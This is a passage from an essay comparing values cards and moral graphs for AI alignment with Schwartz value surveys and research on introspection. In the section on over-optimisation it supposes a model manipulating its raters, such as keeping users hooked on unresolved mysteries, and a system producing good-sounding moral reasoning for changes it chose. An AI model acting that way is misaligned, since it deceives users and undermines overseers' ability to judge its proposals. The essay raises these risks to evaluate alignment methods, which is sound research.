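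GPT-4 wrote all the cards in the institute's trial, which could also make people look more alike than they are. The institute thinks Republicans and Democrats converged in the trial because slogans had been hiding how much they agreed, and this may be partly true. But *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) finds that language models from different developers cluster in a narrower range of values than any human population. Writing down somebody else's values is a different task from answering for oneself, and a participant who gives full answers leaves the model little to invent. But if a short interview leaves gaps, the model has to fill them, and it would probably do so in much the same way for everyone.

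A reader on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI safety, asked whether the researchers had measured what happens when the process changes. To test this, several people and several models could independently write cards from the same transcripts. If Republicans and Democrats still converged regardless of who wrote the cards, the institute's explanation would look much stronger.

### Gentle wording

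GPT-4's cards tend to sound like a kind therapist. They are full of openings, moments and opportunities, and one card for honesty has people attend to sensations in their bodies. The tone is partly deliberate. Edelman and Klingefjord explain in their 2023 proposal that the model words the cards so that people with different ideologies can embrace the same one. If someone offers "white supremacy" or "making the suckers pay", which Edelman and Klingefjord don't count as values, the chatbot looks for a more relatable motive, such as "protecting my community" or "taking agency over my situation". The person has to agree that the new wording captures what they care about.

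This makes sense if the aim is to find something that people can share, but it can make the card a misleading description of the person. A man who enjoys cheating customers may agree that he values taking agency over his situation, and people who read his card won't learn about the cheating.

The model may also soften the wording without being told to. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on the same public debates. In debates with two clear sides, 76.1% of the human essays took a strong stance, compared with 63.4% of the models' essays. In 195 debates from The New York Times, 65.3% of people's main arguments were unique within their debate, but only 3.4% of the models' were. These models wrote their own essays rather than recording someone else's views, so a model that interviews Martin may stay closer to his bluntness, but the differences are large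 enough that researchers should check.

Another result from 2023 concerns whether cards carry over to new situations. Participants saw several cards close in theme to their own, some of which came from one of the other two questions, and selected those that would be wise to apply to their question. They selected 38.3% of the cards from other questions and 38.2% of those from their own. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that cards do carry over. It could also mean that the cards are so agreeable that they suit almost any conversation. Participants did turn down most of the cards they saw, but a card that fits advice about abortion and a question about rioters' weapons equally well may not give a model much guidance on either.

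### Does the format prevent over-optimisation?

Klingefjord and colleagues hope that the cards will also reduce over-optimisation, in which a system pursues a target so hard that it defeats the target's purpose. They argue that constitutive attentional policies are much closer to what people care about than goals and preferences, which are only proxies, so a model that pursues these policies should go less wrong. Each value in the moral graph also applies only in certain contexts, and the context changes during a conversation, so the model is less likely to push any one value too far. They concede that it could still do so within a single context.

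The reader on LessWrong, commenting on *New paper on aligning AI with human values*, liked the work but rejected the first of these arguments. The reader argued that if developers trained a model as hard as they could to produce text that people rate highly on particular values, it would have an incentive to manipulate the raters. With "Igniting Curiosity", for example, it might learn to keep people hooked on mysteries that it never resolves. The reader attributed the good results to the researchers using the cards to prompt a model that had learned from ordinary human writing, which made it pursue the values only mildly.

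On this view, the format mainly determines how much is left to a model's common sense, which people can't inspect, and how much is settled by deliberation that they can. An instruction to be helpful leaves nearly everything to the model's common sense. A card with instructions to look for signs of genuine curiosity gives people more to inspect, but the model still has to judge which signs are genuine and whether curiosity matters in the conversation.

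The reader seems right about this, though moving the line is still useful. If a model with the curiosity card starts stringing people along, critics can point to the item it has misread, which they couldn't do with an instruction like "be helpful". But the card doesn't limit how hard the model pursues what is on it. The reader therefore recommended asking explicitly for something mild and close to ordinary human behaviour, and also warned against a feedback loop in which an AI proposes changes to the moral graph and then optimises for the result.

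Klingefjord and colleagues hope that a superintelligent system could eventually propose new values and links for people to check. The institute's report says this would be safe only if the AI couldn't produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for whatever change it chose. In the 2023 trial, GPT-4 wrote its stories to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Of the 71 possible links with enough votes, the researchers discarded only two because participants disagreed about which value was wiser. The changes may have been improvements, or GPT-4 may have been good at making them sound like improvements. Researchers could test this by having a model write equally careful stories in which people move the other way, from curiosity to discipline, and checking whether participants still reject those changes.

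## Do value words and surveys measure the same thing?

Psychologists can record what people value more quickly with a questionnaire than with an interview. If Martin, the retired bus driver, filled in the latest one by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, he would probably finish within eight minutes and get a score for each of 19 values, such as tradition, personal security and caring for the people close to him. Researchers could compare his answers with those of people in Peru or Vietnam who had rated the same 57 sentences. But they couldn't tell from his scores that he looks for jobs where somebody would miss the work if a child didn't do it.

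### A circle of goals

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, traces them to three problems that all people face: meeting their bodily needs, coordinating with one another, and keeping their groups alive.

Schwartz's original theory, from 1992, arranges ten values in a circle, in this order: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (care for the people one often sees) and universalism (care for everyone and for nature). Neighbouring values are compatible, so one act can serve both, as when a weekend at a music festival offers excitement and pleasure. Values on opposite sides usually conflict, so someone who wants excitement often has to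 give up some security. Schwartz thinks the values blend into one another, and researchers can divide the circle as finely as their work requires. In 2012 he and his colleagues divided it into 19 values, separating, for example, the wish to be reliable from the wish to care for people.

In the Schwartz Value Survey, the older of his two main instruments, people rate values directly. They read a list of 57 abstract terms such as "equality" and "wealth", pick out the most and least important, and then rate each term from −1 (opposed to my values) to 7 (of supreme importance). The survey worked less well with teenagers and people with little schooling, so Schwartz developed the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which doesn't use the word "values". Each item describes somebody in a sentence or two, and respondents rate how much that person is like them. "It is important to her to have a good time",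 for instance, measures hedonism.

Some people rate everything highly, so researchers usually centre the scores by subtracting each person's average rating from each of their ratings. Suppose Ana gives tradition a 5 and averages 5.3 over the whole questionnaire, while Ben gives it a 4 and averages 3.2. Ana's rating is higher, but her centred score is −0.3 and Ben's is +0.8.

Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, argues that relative importance guides action. In his example, someone who rates tradition highly may still stay in bed on Sunday instead of going to church if pleasure matters more to her. Borg and Bardi explain that researchers usually treat a person's average rating as a habit of answering, such as a tendency to agree with any item. Centring removes that average, but if Ana really does care more than Ben about nearly everything, it removes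 that difference too.

### How well the circle holds up

To test the theory, researchers draw a map on which two values lie close together if people who rate one highly tend to rate the other highly. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, reported evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries. Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) tested the 19-value version on 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. When they pooled the groups, all 19 values fell in the predicted order. All 49 groups' maps closely matched the pooled map on one of its two dimensions, and 40 closely matched it on the other. Only Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly departed from it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, found that the questionnaire measured the 19 values consistently among 9,590 people in China.

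The scores for single values are less reliable. Three sentences measure each of the 19 values. For 15 of the values, people's answers to the three sentences agreed well enough in at least 41 of the 49 groups, but for humility they agreed well enough in only four. Schwartz and Cieciuch also warn against comparing the groups' averages, because people in two countries who care equally about tradition may still rate it differently.

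People's values seem fairly stable over time. Across 35 studies of major life events, values changed only slightly on average. But the results varied widely, and large changes in opposite directions could average out to a small one.

Groups also rank the values similarly. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) found that benevolence, self-direction and universalism usually rank highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of samples, the ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the overall one (1 would be a perfect match). These are averages, so people within a country can still differ a lot. But if most societies rank benevolence near the top, many of their disagreements about how to treat people must be about something the ranking leaves out.

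### What the scores predict

Scores for some values predict behaviour better than scores for others. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared people's scores with how often they did things that express each value. Stimulation and tradition related strongly to behaviour, hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction moderately, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only marginally. Bardi and Schwartz suspect that social norms weaken the connection. For example, nearly everyone helps a friend move house because it is expected, including people who would rather not.

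Earlier researchers had chosen behaviours that ought to express the values. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, instead asked 703 people in Poland how often in the past year they had done each of 209 ordinary things, from washing dishes to going to a casino. Most correlations with values were weak. Tradition correlated 0.36 with saying a blessing at meals, and self-direction in ideas correlated 0.32 with buying books. But valuing care for people close to oneself correlated only 0.04 with volunteering, and valuing equality and justice correlated 0.05 with giving to charity.

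Values predicted sets of acts better than single acts. When Skimina and colleagues combined the ten acts most closely related to each value, the correlations ranged from 0.25 to 0.45 and averaged 0.32, so a value typically accounted for about a tenth of the differences between people. These figures are probably too high, because they picked the ten acts using the same data, and some acts will have been included by chance.

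Very large samples do show broad links between values and behaviour. *Understanding prosocial and antisocial behaviours* (2024) combined data on 176,216 people in 78 countries and found that those with values and traits focused on other people generally did more to help others and less to harm them. Value words may also follow behaviour over time. Bardi, Calogero and Mullen's *A New Archival Approach to the Study of Values and Value–Behavior Relations* counted words related to each value in American newspapers from 1900 to 2000 and found that the counts were related to objective indicators of behaviour that expresses those values. So the words do carry meaning, although newspaper counts can't show what any one reader meant by them.

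### Three kinds of honesty

A survey in Schwartz's tradition treats "honest" as a single value. The Common Cause Foundation's (2023) redrawn map of his value words places it among the benevolence words, with "loyal" and "responsible". Klingefjord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of honesty, with separate cards for Epistemic Humility, Honest Exchange and Embodied Authenticity.

Suppose three vets all give honesty the highest rating, and each has to tell a farmer whether an operation would save his old dog. One lives by Epistemic Humility, which includes attending to doubts that come from the limits of her methods and the difference between facts and speculation. She notices she has seen only four such operations, so she says the odds are perhaps even but she could easily be wrong. Another lives by Honest Exchange, and looks for precise phrasings and openings for the other person to share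 what they know. He worries that the farmer will hear "a fair chance" as a promise, so he describes the weeks of recovery and asks how the dog has been at home. The last lives by Embodied Authenticity. Her chest tightens as she begins to recommend the operation, and she says instead that she wouldn't put her own dog through it.

None of the vets lies, but the farmer's decision about the operation might depend on which one the farmer talks to. The vet who worries about evidence may also object that a tight chest is weak evidence of a dog's chances, and the one who trusts her body may think that "perhaps even" is a way to avoid giving an opinion.

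The three cards may not belong to the same part of Schwartz's circle. Embodied Authenticity includes speaking from the heart when it feels risky, which looks closer to self-direction than to benevolence. Honest Exchange has something in common with tolerance, which Schwartz puts under universalism. If so, the vets' identical ratings for "honest" combine motives that his theory is meant to separate.

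This is mainly a problem for one-word items. Portraits such as "It is important to her never to annoy anyone" leave less room for interpretation than a word like "polite." But this portrait still describes a result she wants, not what she looks for when she chooses. One woman who fits it may watch people's faces, while another avoids talking about politics. The portrait also doesn't specify why this is important to her. An employee who avoids annoying people only to keep her job could truthfully answer "very much like me."

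Schwartz leaves out context because he wants to measure what matters to people in general. He accepts that their priorities vary by situation, and says researchers can reword the instructions to ask about values at work or in the family. That would make the survey more like a values card, though it would still score the same 19 goals.

The theories are more alike than the instruments. Schwartz and Cieciuch write that a value directs people's perceptions as well as their decisions. Skimina and colleagues add that someone who values benevolence won't always act benevolently, but is particularly sensitive to situations that call for it. Edelman could agree, but he would want to know which situations, and what in them, the person is sensitive to.

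### Values that people can barely defend

*Values as truisms* (Maio and Olson, 1998) reports three experiments testing whether values are truisms, meaning beliefs that most people share but rarely question and so have few arguments ready to support. If people had already thought carefully about their values, reviewing their reasons should barely change their ratings. Participants who analysed their reasons for particular values did change their ratings. In the second experiment, this happened only when the researchers had not given participants supporting arguments. The third found the effect among people who differed in a range of personal characteristics.

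In *The vulnerability of values to attack* (Bernard, Maio and Olson, 2003), people who had first worked out a defence of equality were less persuaded by a message attacking it than people who had prepared no defence. This makes sense if most people believe in equality but have never needed to argue for it.

These experiments are evidence against treating a high rating as a considered judgement, but they don't show that the value is missing from people's lives. McDowell's kind person may lack even the concept of kindness and still notice when a friend needs comfort. In Maio and Olson's experiments she would have few arguments to give, and her rating of "helpful" might well change, but she might still notice exactly what she noticed before.

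The results also raise a problem for values cards. The chatbot asks people what good thing a rule is meant to make possible, which is much like asking for their reasons, so the interview might produce the kind of change that Maio and Olson found. If the chatbot then offers a well-worded item, it may provide the missing support and could leave the person more confident of the value than before the interview.

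In Opinion Science's interview *Values with Greg Maio*, Maio says that people may agree on equality as an abstract principle but disagree about how to achieve it or where exactly it matters. He therefore thinks abstract values could help bridge divides. The Meaning Alignment Institute hopes to bridge them by moving instead from slogans to the particular things people attend to. Both could work, because people on both sides of an argument will accept the word "equality", whereas a slogan such as "Abortion is murder" identifies one side. But two people who agree on equality still have to decide what to do, and then they face the differences Maio mentions.

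### Can there be a complete list?

Edelman argues that no short list of universal human values could be complete. Anyone who writes one will drift towards words such as "community" and "success", which don't tell people what to look for, and will leave out more specific values that only small groups have discovered. He estimates that there are millions of these. English church bell-ringers, for example, may learn to listen for the gap in the sound that their own bell has to fill, and come to think that an evening spent listening like this is part of a good life. A survey might record this value as tradition or reliability.

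Schwartz can reply that he never claimed to list every value. His circle is like a colour wheel, on which ten names can cover every colour even though there are more than ten shades. The name "green" is useless to a painter who needs a particular grey-green, but the wheel is still complete. The circle can be complete in this sense without contradicting Edelman's claim, as long as every specific value falls somewhere on it. It is not obvious that they all do, because Embodied Authenticity and the bell-ringers' listening are hard to place.

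The number of values also depends on how researchers count them. If they applied the 2024 rule for merging cards strictly, hardly any two people would share a value, and the list would be long whatever people were like. But even with looser merging, three questions produced 85 cards. A collection that covered work, illness, friendship and the rest of life would presumably run to thousands. Edelman's best defence of counting so finely is that the differences matter in practice, as they did to the farmer with the old dog.

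### What each method leaves out

Surveys have practical advantages. The 19-value questionnaire takes most people four to eight minutes, and researchers can give the same sentences to thousands of people and add up the answers without needing a language model to decide which ones mean the same thing. A shorter 21-item version, used in the European Social Survey, can separate only seven of the ten original values, according to Schwartz and Cieciuch. Decades of research connect survey scores to behaviour, though often weakly. The evidence for values cards is still mostly that participants approve of them, which doesn't show whether people would come up with the same card a month later or act on it.

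Surveys also record priorities, which cards do not. Two parents may both have the card "Igniting Curiosity", even if one would set it aside as soon as the house got noisy. Their cards would be identical, but their centred survey scores for self-direction and conformity might differ. The moral graph also doesn't record how much each person would give up for a value.

On the other hand, a card might explain behaviour that surveys can't. Skimina and colleagues discuss acts that some people perform because of one value and others because of the opposite value. A man may join the army because he wants adventure, and his cousin because the family has always served. If both kinds of recruit are equally common, enlisting will correlate with neither stimulation nor tradition, even though values led both men to enlist. Asking each man what he was looking for when he chose would reveal the difference.

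So a score mostly shows how much a broad goal matters to someone, while a card mostly shows what the person looks for in a certain kind of choice. They compete when somebody uses one in place of the other. A company that trained its chatbot to be honest because its customers rated honesty highly would still not know which of the three vets the chatbot should resemble. A government that wanted to know whether its citizens were becoming more concerned with security would learn little from their cards.

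### Giving both to the same people

Researchers could measure how much a card adds by giving the same people a card interview and a survey. The 2023 trial had about six people per card, too few for most comparisons. A better study would focus on a single context, such as giving someone unwelcome news, and recruit several hundred people who do this often, including vets, teachers and editors.

Each participant would first talk to an actor who wants an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw. The conversation should come first because someone who has just approved a card about misunderstandings may then check for them. Judges who knew nothing about the participants would count how often each one admitted uncertainty, checked that the actor had understood, or spoke from personal conviction. Participants would then rate "honest" and complete the portraits twice, once in the usual form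 and once with instructions to answer about their work. Without the second version, the card would have an unfair advantage, since a question about work should predict behaviour at work better than a question about life in general.

Half of the participants would take the survey first, and the other half would have the interview for the card first, in case talking about their values changes their ratings. A month later, everyone would repeat the survey and be interviewed again by someone who hadn't seen their first card.

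In Skimina and colleagues' second study, 374 people reported seven times a day for a week what they had been doing in the last 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them as they did it. Researchers could use the same method but add a question about what people had been looking out for, then check whether the answers matched their cards.

If Edelman is right, people who rate honesty equally but have different cards should behave differently with the actor, even after the researchers account for the survey about work. The surveys might still better predict who mentions the flaw at all when keeping quiet is easier, because that depends on how much honesty matters to a person compared with getting along. But if the cards changed from month to month, or if people with different cards handled the actor in the same way, the extra detail on the cards would mostly reflect good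 writing rather than differences in people's values.

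## Can people report what they attend to when they choose?

In his interview with the chatbot, Martin says he looks for jobs that somebody would miss if a child didn't do them. If his card describes him accurately, he was looking for such a job when he put his daughter in charge of the dog, and this influenced his decision. He also has to know why he has this policy, because if he adopted it only to get the chores done, it isn't a value in Edelman's sense.

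People can know what they attend to when they choose but be wrong about whether it affects their choice, or about why they started attending to it. A man who reads the calorie count of every dish on a menu, then orders the pie as he always does, knows what he attends to but is mistaken if he thinks it influences what he eats. His wife may choose by the calorie count but believe she started doing so for her health, when she was actually copying her sister.

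### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. When asked why they made a choice, people rely on theories about what usually causes such a choice. They answer correctly if the real cause was noticeable and plausible, but tend to answer wrongly otherwise.

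In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

The shoppers seem to have been wrong about what influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson also describe studies of how options come to mind, which is where Edelman looks for a person's values. In one, they had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. The word pairs raised the share of students who gave the expected answer, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers.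 They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

In a much older experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier, people had to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart for anyone to hold both. When they were stuck, Maier walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord, even after persistent questioning. Some had also seen a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead.

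This is a problem for Edelman's proposal that an interviewer ask Janet which policy brought each of her options to mind. She might say she thought of sharing childcare because she was looking for ways to take responsibility, when a neighbour's pram in the hallway gave her the idea. But Maier's participants were wrong only about what had prompted their idea. They knew they had been looking for a way to join the cords, and otherwise they would probably not have seen the use of the swinging cord. The attentional account depends mainly on people knowing what they were looking for, and Janet could know that without realising that the pram had prompted her idea.

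Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They add that their own predictions of what would influence participants were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Later researchers found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. For three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other photograph instead.

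People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of 354 trials, and in no more than 26% when counting those who said afterwards that they had suspected something. Most people who missed the swap explained why they preferred the face they had just rejected, and some mentioned features that only this face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as the ones people gave for their real choices. A few people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn.

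Hall (2010) reports similar results for jam and tea in *Magic at the Marketplace*. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

These experiments show that people can give false reasons fluently and confidently, but they don't show how often people's reasons are false when nobody has tricked them. Handing someone the wrong photograph gives her strong evidence that she chose it. If she had been handed the right one, the reason she gave might have been true.

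In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) did the same with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements, either general principles or positions on issues then in the Swedish news. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two of the statements. For example, someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of e-mail should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. When the researchers asked people to read out their answers and explain them, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before.

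People with stronger opinions on a statement noticed reversals more often, but they still missed 31% of them when they had chosen an extreme end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

Edelman could say that agreeing with a principle is not a value in his sense, so it isn't surprising that people's agreement is so easily reversed. That is a fair answer about attention, since someone who mistakenly argues for monitoring e-mail may still look out for the same things when she decides whether to read her teenage son's messages. But his account also depends on people's opinions about what belongs to a good life, and these are much like the opinions in the survey. If someone showed Martin an old form on which he had apparently written that children shouldn't have to feel responsible for others, he might defend that view even if he had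 never held it.

### What people can remember

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, explain why some reports are accurate and others aren't. While people are attending to something, they hold it in short-term memory and can put it into words. But people who are asked about something they never attended to have to infer the answer. Ericsson and Simon think this accounts for the inaccurate reports that other researchers found.

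This suits the attentional account in one respect, because it implies that people can best report what they attend to. It also implies that they are less reliable when they say why they did something. Ericsson and Simon write that people's motives may not be directly available to them, or may not be available at all.

The timing and wording of the question also matter. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that what people said while making a decision generally revealed more about the steps they took than what they said afterwards. Ericsson and Simon warn against asking people at the end of a long series of tasks how they did them, since they will have to construct a general answer from whatever they remember. Mental processes also become automatic with practice, which leaves people less to report. A nurse who has looked for signs of pain in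 patients' faces for 20 years may therefore be worse at describing what she looks for than a student who learned to do it last month.

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that researchers in many studies asked people the wrong question. They propose that researchers testing awareness should ask only about what is relevant to the choice, as soon as possible after it, with enough cues to help people remember, and without pressure to give a particular answer.

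Newell and Shanks repeat an earlier criticism that the stockings study fails on relevance. Shoppers usually looked at the pairs from left to right. If they compared each pair with the one before it, and preferred the new pair as long as it seemed no worse, they would always choose the last pair, because the stockings were identical. The shoppers would then have been right to say that they had chosen by quality, and position would have mattered only because it determined the order in which they looked. Newell and Shanks compare the shoppers to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, where it would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her.

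This reading is plausible, though nobody asked the shoppers whether they had used such a rule. They would still be wrong about the stockings, since the pair they chose was no better than the others. Similarly, a hostess may be right that she went over to a guest because he looked ill at ease, even if he was only tired.

Newell and Shanks also distinguish what influences a person at the moment of choice from events long before that led to the choice. Suppose a diner orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, and she believes this because her mother told her when she was a child. She may have forgotten what her mother said, but she can still correctly say why she ordered the spinach.

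This is another reason to prefer Edelman's 2024 definition to the 2021 one. Under the 2021 definition, Martin would have to remember what he concluded when his daughter was eleven, whereas under the 2024 definition he only has to know whether he thinks looking for such jobs is part of living well.

### Weights that people report and weights they use

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices, each between two imaginary rental homes described in a table by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used certain shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute. The researchers compared these reports with the weights and shortcuts that best explained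 each person's choices.

In two studies where people chose between homes, the correlation between the reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86. It was 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and then had to watch the trailer of one they had picked. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. Reports of shortcuts were less accurate. Between 35% and 47% of people got all of these right, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

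Nisbett and Wilson claimed that people explain their choices no better than an observer could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to another person and paid that person to work out the weights. The participants were clearly more accurate, by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers had seen the same choices, so the participants probably knew something about how they had made them.

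The results surprised other researchers as well. Morris and colleagues described the study with homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted one as high as 0.80.

This is good evidence that people can know what influences their choices. It is weaker evidence that they can report what they attended to without help, because the researchers gave them the list of attributes. It also doesn't show whether they know why an attribute matters to them. Two people could both give a large kitchen a weight of 0.6, one because she thinks cooking for friends is part of a good life and the other because she needs somewhere to put a freezer.

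The task also made it unusually easy for people to report how they chose. The researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and had laid out the attributes side by side. People also had little reason to deceive themselves about kitchens. Morris and colleagues note that people may be less accurate about choices that affect others, since they may not want to know about their own biases or admit to them. In a conference poster on choosing schools, Cash (2021) reports "surprisingly low" correlations, across two studies, between the weights people stated and those inferred from their choices.

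Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. In this research, people who described themselves as more reflective were no more accurate than anyone else, so those descriptions didn't help identify whose reports to trust.

Studies of experts suggest that the way researchers ask makes a large difference. Newell and Shanks describe a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the weights they stated correlated only 0.34 with the weights inferred from their decisions. In another study, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs to 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months later, the researchers showed each doctor 12 bar charts of different doctors' weights and asked them to pick the three closest to their own. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So people may recognise how they choose even when they can't describe it well.

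Interviews can also help. For 12 of the 19 flight instructors in one study, the policies they described in structured interviews predicted their judgements better than weights inferred from their earlier judgements did. This is probably the closest precedent for a values card, but the study was small and covered only professional judgements. Flight instructors may also be better than most people at describing what they look for, because they have to explain it to pupils.

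### Edelman's checks

In his 2021 draft, Edelman suggests several ways to check whether someone has an attentional policy. One is to ask about recent occasions when it applied and what options the person found by following it. Someone with a policy of being vulnerable should be able to name several opportunities to be vulnerable, including some they didn't take.

Asking for an example is a good check because an example is harder to invent than a general claim. Ericsson and Simon make a similar point about problem-solving. If people say only that they broke a problem into smaller steps, they might be guessing, but if they can name steps that fit the problem and the rest of the evidence, they probably remember them. Options a person rejected are especially useful, since nobody else could have observed them.

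However, the wording of Edelman's question makes it easy to find examples in hindsight. Almost anyone who looks back over last week for chances to be vulnerable will remember a conversation in which they could have said more, but they may not have thought of saying it at the time. An interviewer could avoid this by asking what the person considered saying in three recent conversations, without mentioning vulnerability, and then counting how many of those options involved being vulnerable.

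Edelman also expects people to know when their policy doesn't apply. He makes two exceptions to his own policy of vulnerability, one when giving directions and one for his father, but they are very different kinds of evidence. Someone who had never been vulnerable could name the first, because it is common knowledge that vulnerability is out of place when giving directions. A stranger could not have guessed the exception for his father. An interviewer could therefore ask someone else from a similar background to guess a person's exceptions, and count only those the guesser missed.

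His remaining suggestions are to rely on other people's testimony and on records of behaviour. A person widely admired for wit probably looks for witty things to say, and a person's purchases may show that they shop by price. Testimony is weaker evidence than it seems, because some people are funny without trying. Purchases are better evidence of what influences a choice, but a shopper who always buys the cheapest rice might just like the taste. Researchers could test this by changing the price and seeing whether she switches.

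An eye-tracker could record whether she looks at the price label, but not what she is looking for. She might be checking the packet's weight, which is printed on the same label. If she looks longer at the rice she ends up buying, looking may have made her want it, or she may have looked longer because she already wanted it. As with Edelman in the supermarket, a researcher would still have to ask her whether she thinks thrift is part of living well.

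### What Martin's card leaves uncertain

The interviews for values cards meet few of the conditions under which people report accurately. Martin is describing a decision he may have made decades ago, when his daughter was eleven. He may remember the dog waiting at the door so clearly because of what happened later. If he noticed only afterwards that the dog had come to rely on her, he is describing something he learned from his choice rather than something he was looking for when he made it.

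Some of the chatbot's questions get more trustworthy answers than others. Asking someone for a particular time when he lived by the value is better than asking what he attends to in similar choices, because he has something definite to remember. When people can't think of such a time and the chatbot asks what somebody they admire would attend to, they can only guess, as the observers did with the homes, so their answers can't be reports of attention. It may still be useful to know what they admire, but the card doesn't distinguish these items from the rest.

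Klingefjord and colleagues also asked participants how ChatGPT should answer somebody else's question, a choice most of them had never faced. A woman who says the reply should look for ways to affirm the user's autonomy may be describing what she thinks a good adviser would do, but if a friend asked her the same question, she might spend the conversation trying to find out who the father was.

The chatbot's flattering wording adds to the difficulty because it gives Martin no reason to say that he chose the dog because he hated walking it in the rain, and the chatbot can't find this out unless he says it. The chatbot has also presented the finished card as his own, which puts him in a similar position to the people in the park, whose survey forms seemed to show what they had written.

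Researchers could test how closely participants read their cards by changing one item before asking for approval. Martin's card might list jobs that a child can finish without help, instead of jobs that somebody would miss. If most people failed to notice, their approval would show little about what they attend to. Immediate objections would be a good sign, though people might only be remembering what they had told the chatbot. The doctors faced a harder test because their charts were based on what they had done.

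### Checking a card against what people do

A better experiment would compare cards with behaviour, and check separately what people attend to, what influences them and whether they care about it for its own sake. Suppose researchers recruit 200 people who run weekend camps for ten-year-olds, including Martin, who now helps at one. They often choose jobs for the children, and the researchers can vary the jobs.

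Before anybody mentions values, each leader would plan a weekend's chores while thinking aloud. The researchers would ask them to say whatever came to mind but not to explain it, because Ericsson and Simon argue that asking for explanations can change how people think. A week later, a chatbot without access to the recordings would interview the leaders and write their cards. Judges would then read each leader's planning transcript and try to pick that leader's card out of five. If they guessed, they would be right a fifth of the time. If they did much better than that, the cards would record something the leaders attended to while planning. If Martin talked only about which jobs would keep the boys quiet, his card would look doubtful.

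The researchers would also test influence by having the leaders choose between pairs of jobs before the interview. The descriptions would vary independently in how much work a job involved, how enjoyable it was, whether a child could manage it alone and whether anyone would miss it if it wasn't done. For example, leaders might choose between filling the water bottles for a hike and painting a sign for a hut that nobody uses. If Martin's card is right, he should often choose the bottles even when the sign would be more fun. The researchers would pay observers to write a card for each leader using only that leader's choices. If these cards predicted a new set of choices as well as the cards from the interviews did, the interviews would have added little to watching what people do.

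Finally, the researchers would use a version of Edelman's question about benefits. They would also ask leaders to choose jobs for an imagined camp where the children already do their chores cheerfully and grow up to be dependable whichever jobs they have. The leaders would know that jobs somebody would miss if they weren't done took longer to organise. A leader who still preferred those jobs probably sees them as more than a way to get results. Some leaders won't believe in such a camp, and others may choose what looks good, so the researchers could also offer them a real choice at their next camp, between spending an hour finding such jobs and taking that hour off while an assistant hands out equally effective ones.

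None of this would show whether the leaders remember why they adopted their policies. To find out, researchers would have to interview new leaders during their first summer, when some are only beginning to look for such jobs, and again a few years later. Martin may have started looking for them because a boy at his first camp refused to do anything else, and may have forgotten this by the time he explains that children need to be counted on.

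## Can a value that gives a life meaning be morally bad?

Suppose one of the 200 camp leaders in that experiment, Conrad, has an accurate card that is nothing like Martin's. He watches the boys in his cabin for signs of disloyalty. He notices who laughs when he trips, who complains to his parents about the food and who would rather sit with another leader's group, and he looks for ways to punish them. The boy who complained scrubs pans while the others go canoeing. Conrad treats his friends much the same way. He thinks a man who lets a betrayal go unpunished has no self-respect, and he sees something fine in taking revenge in person.

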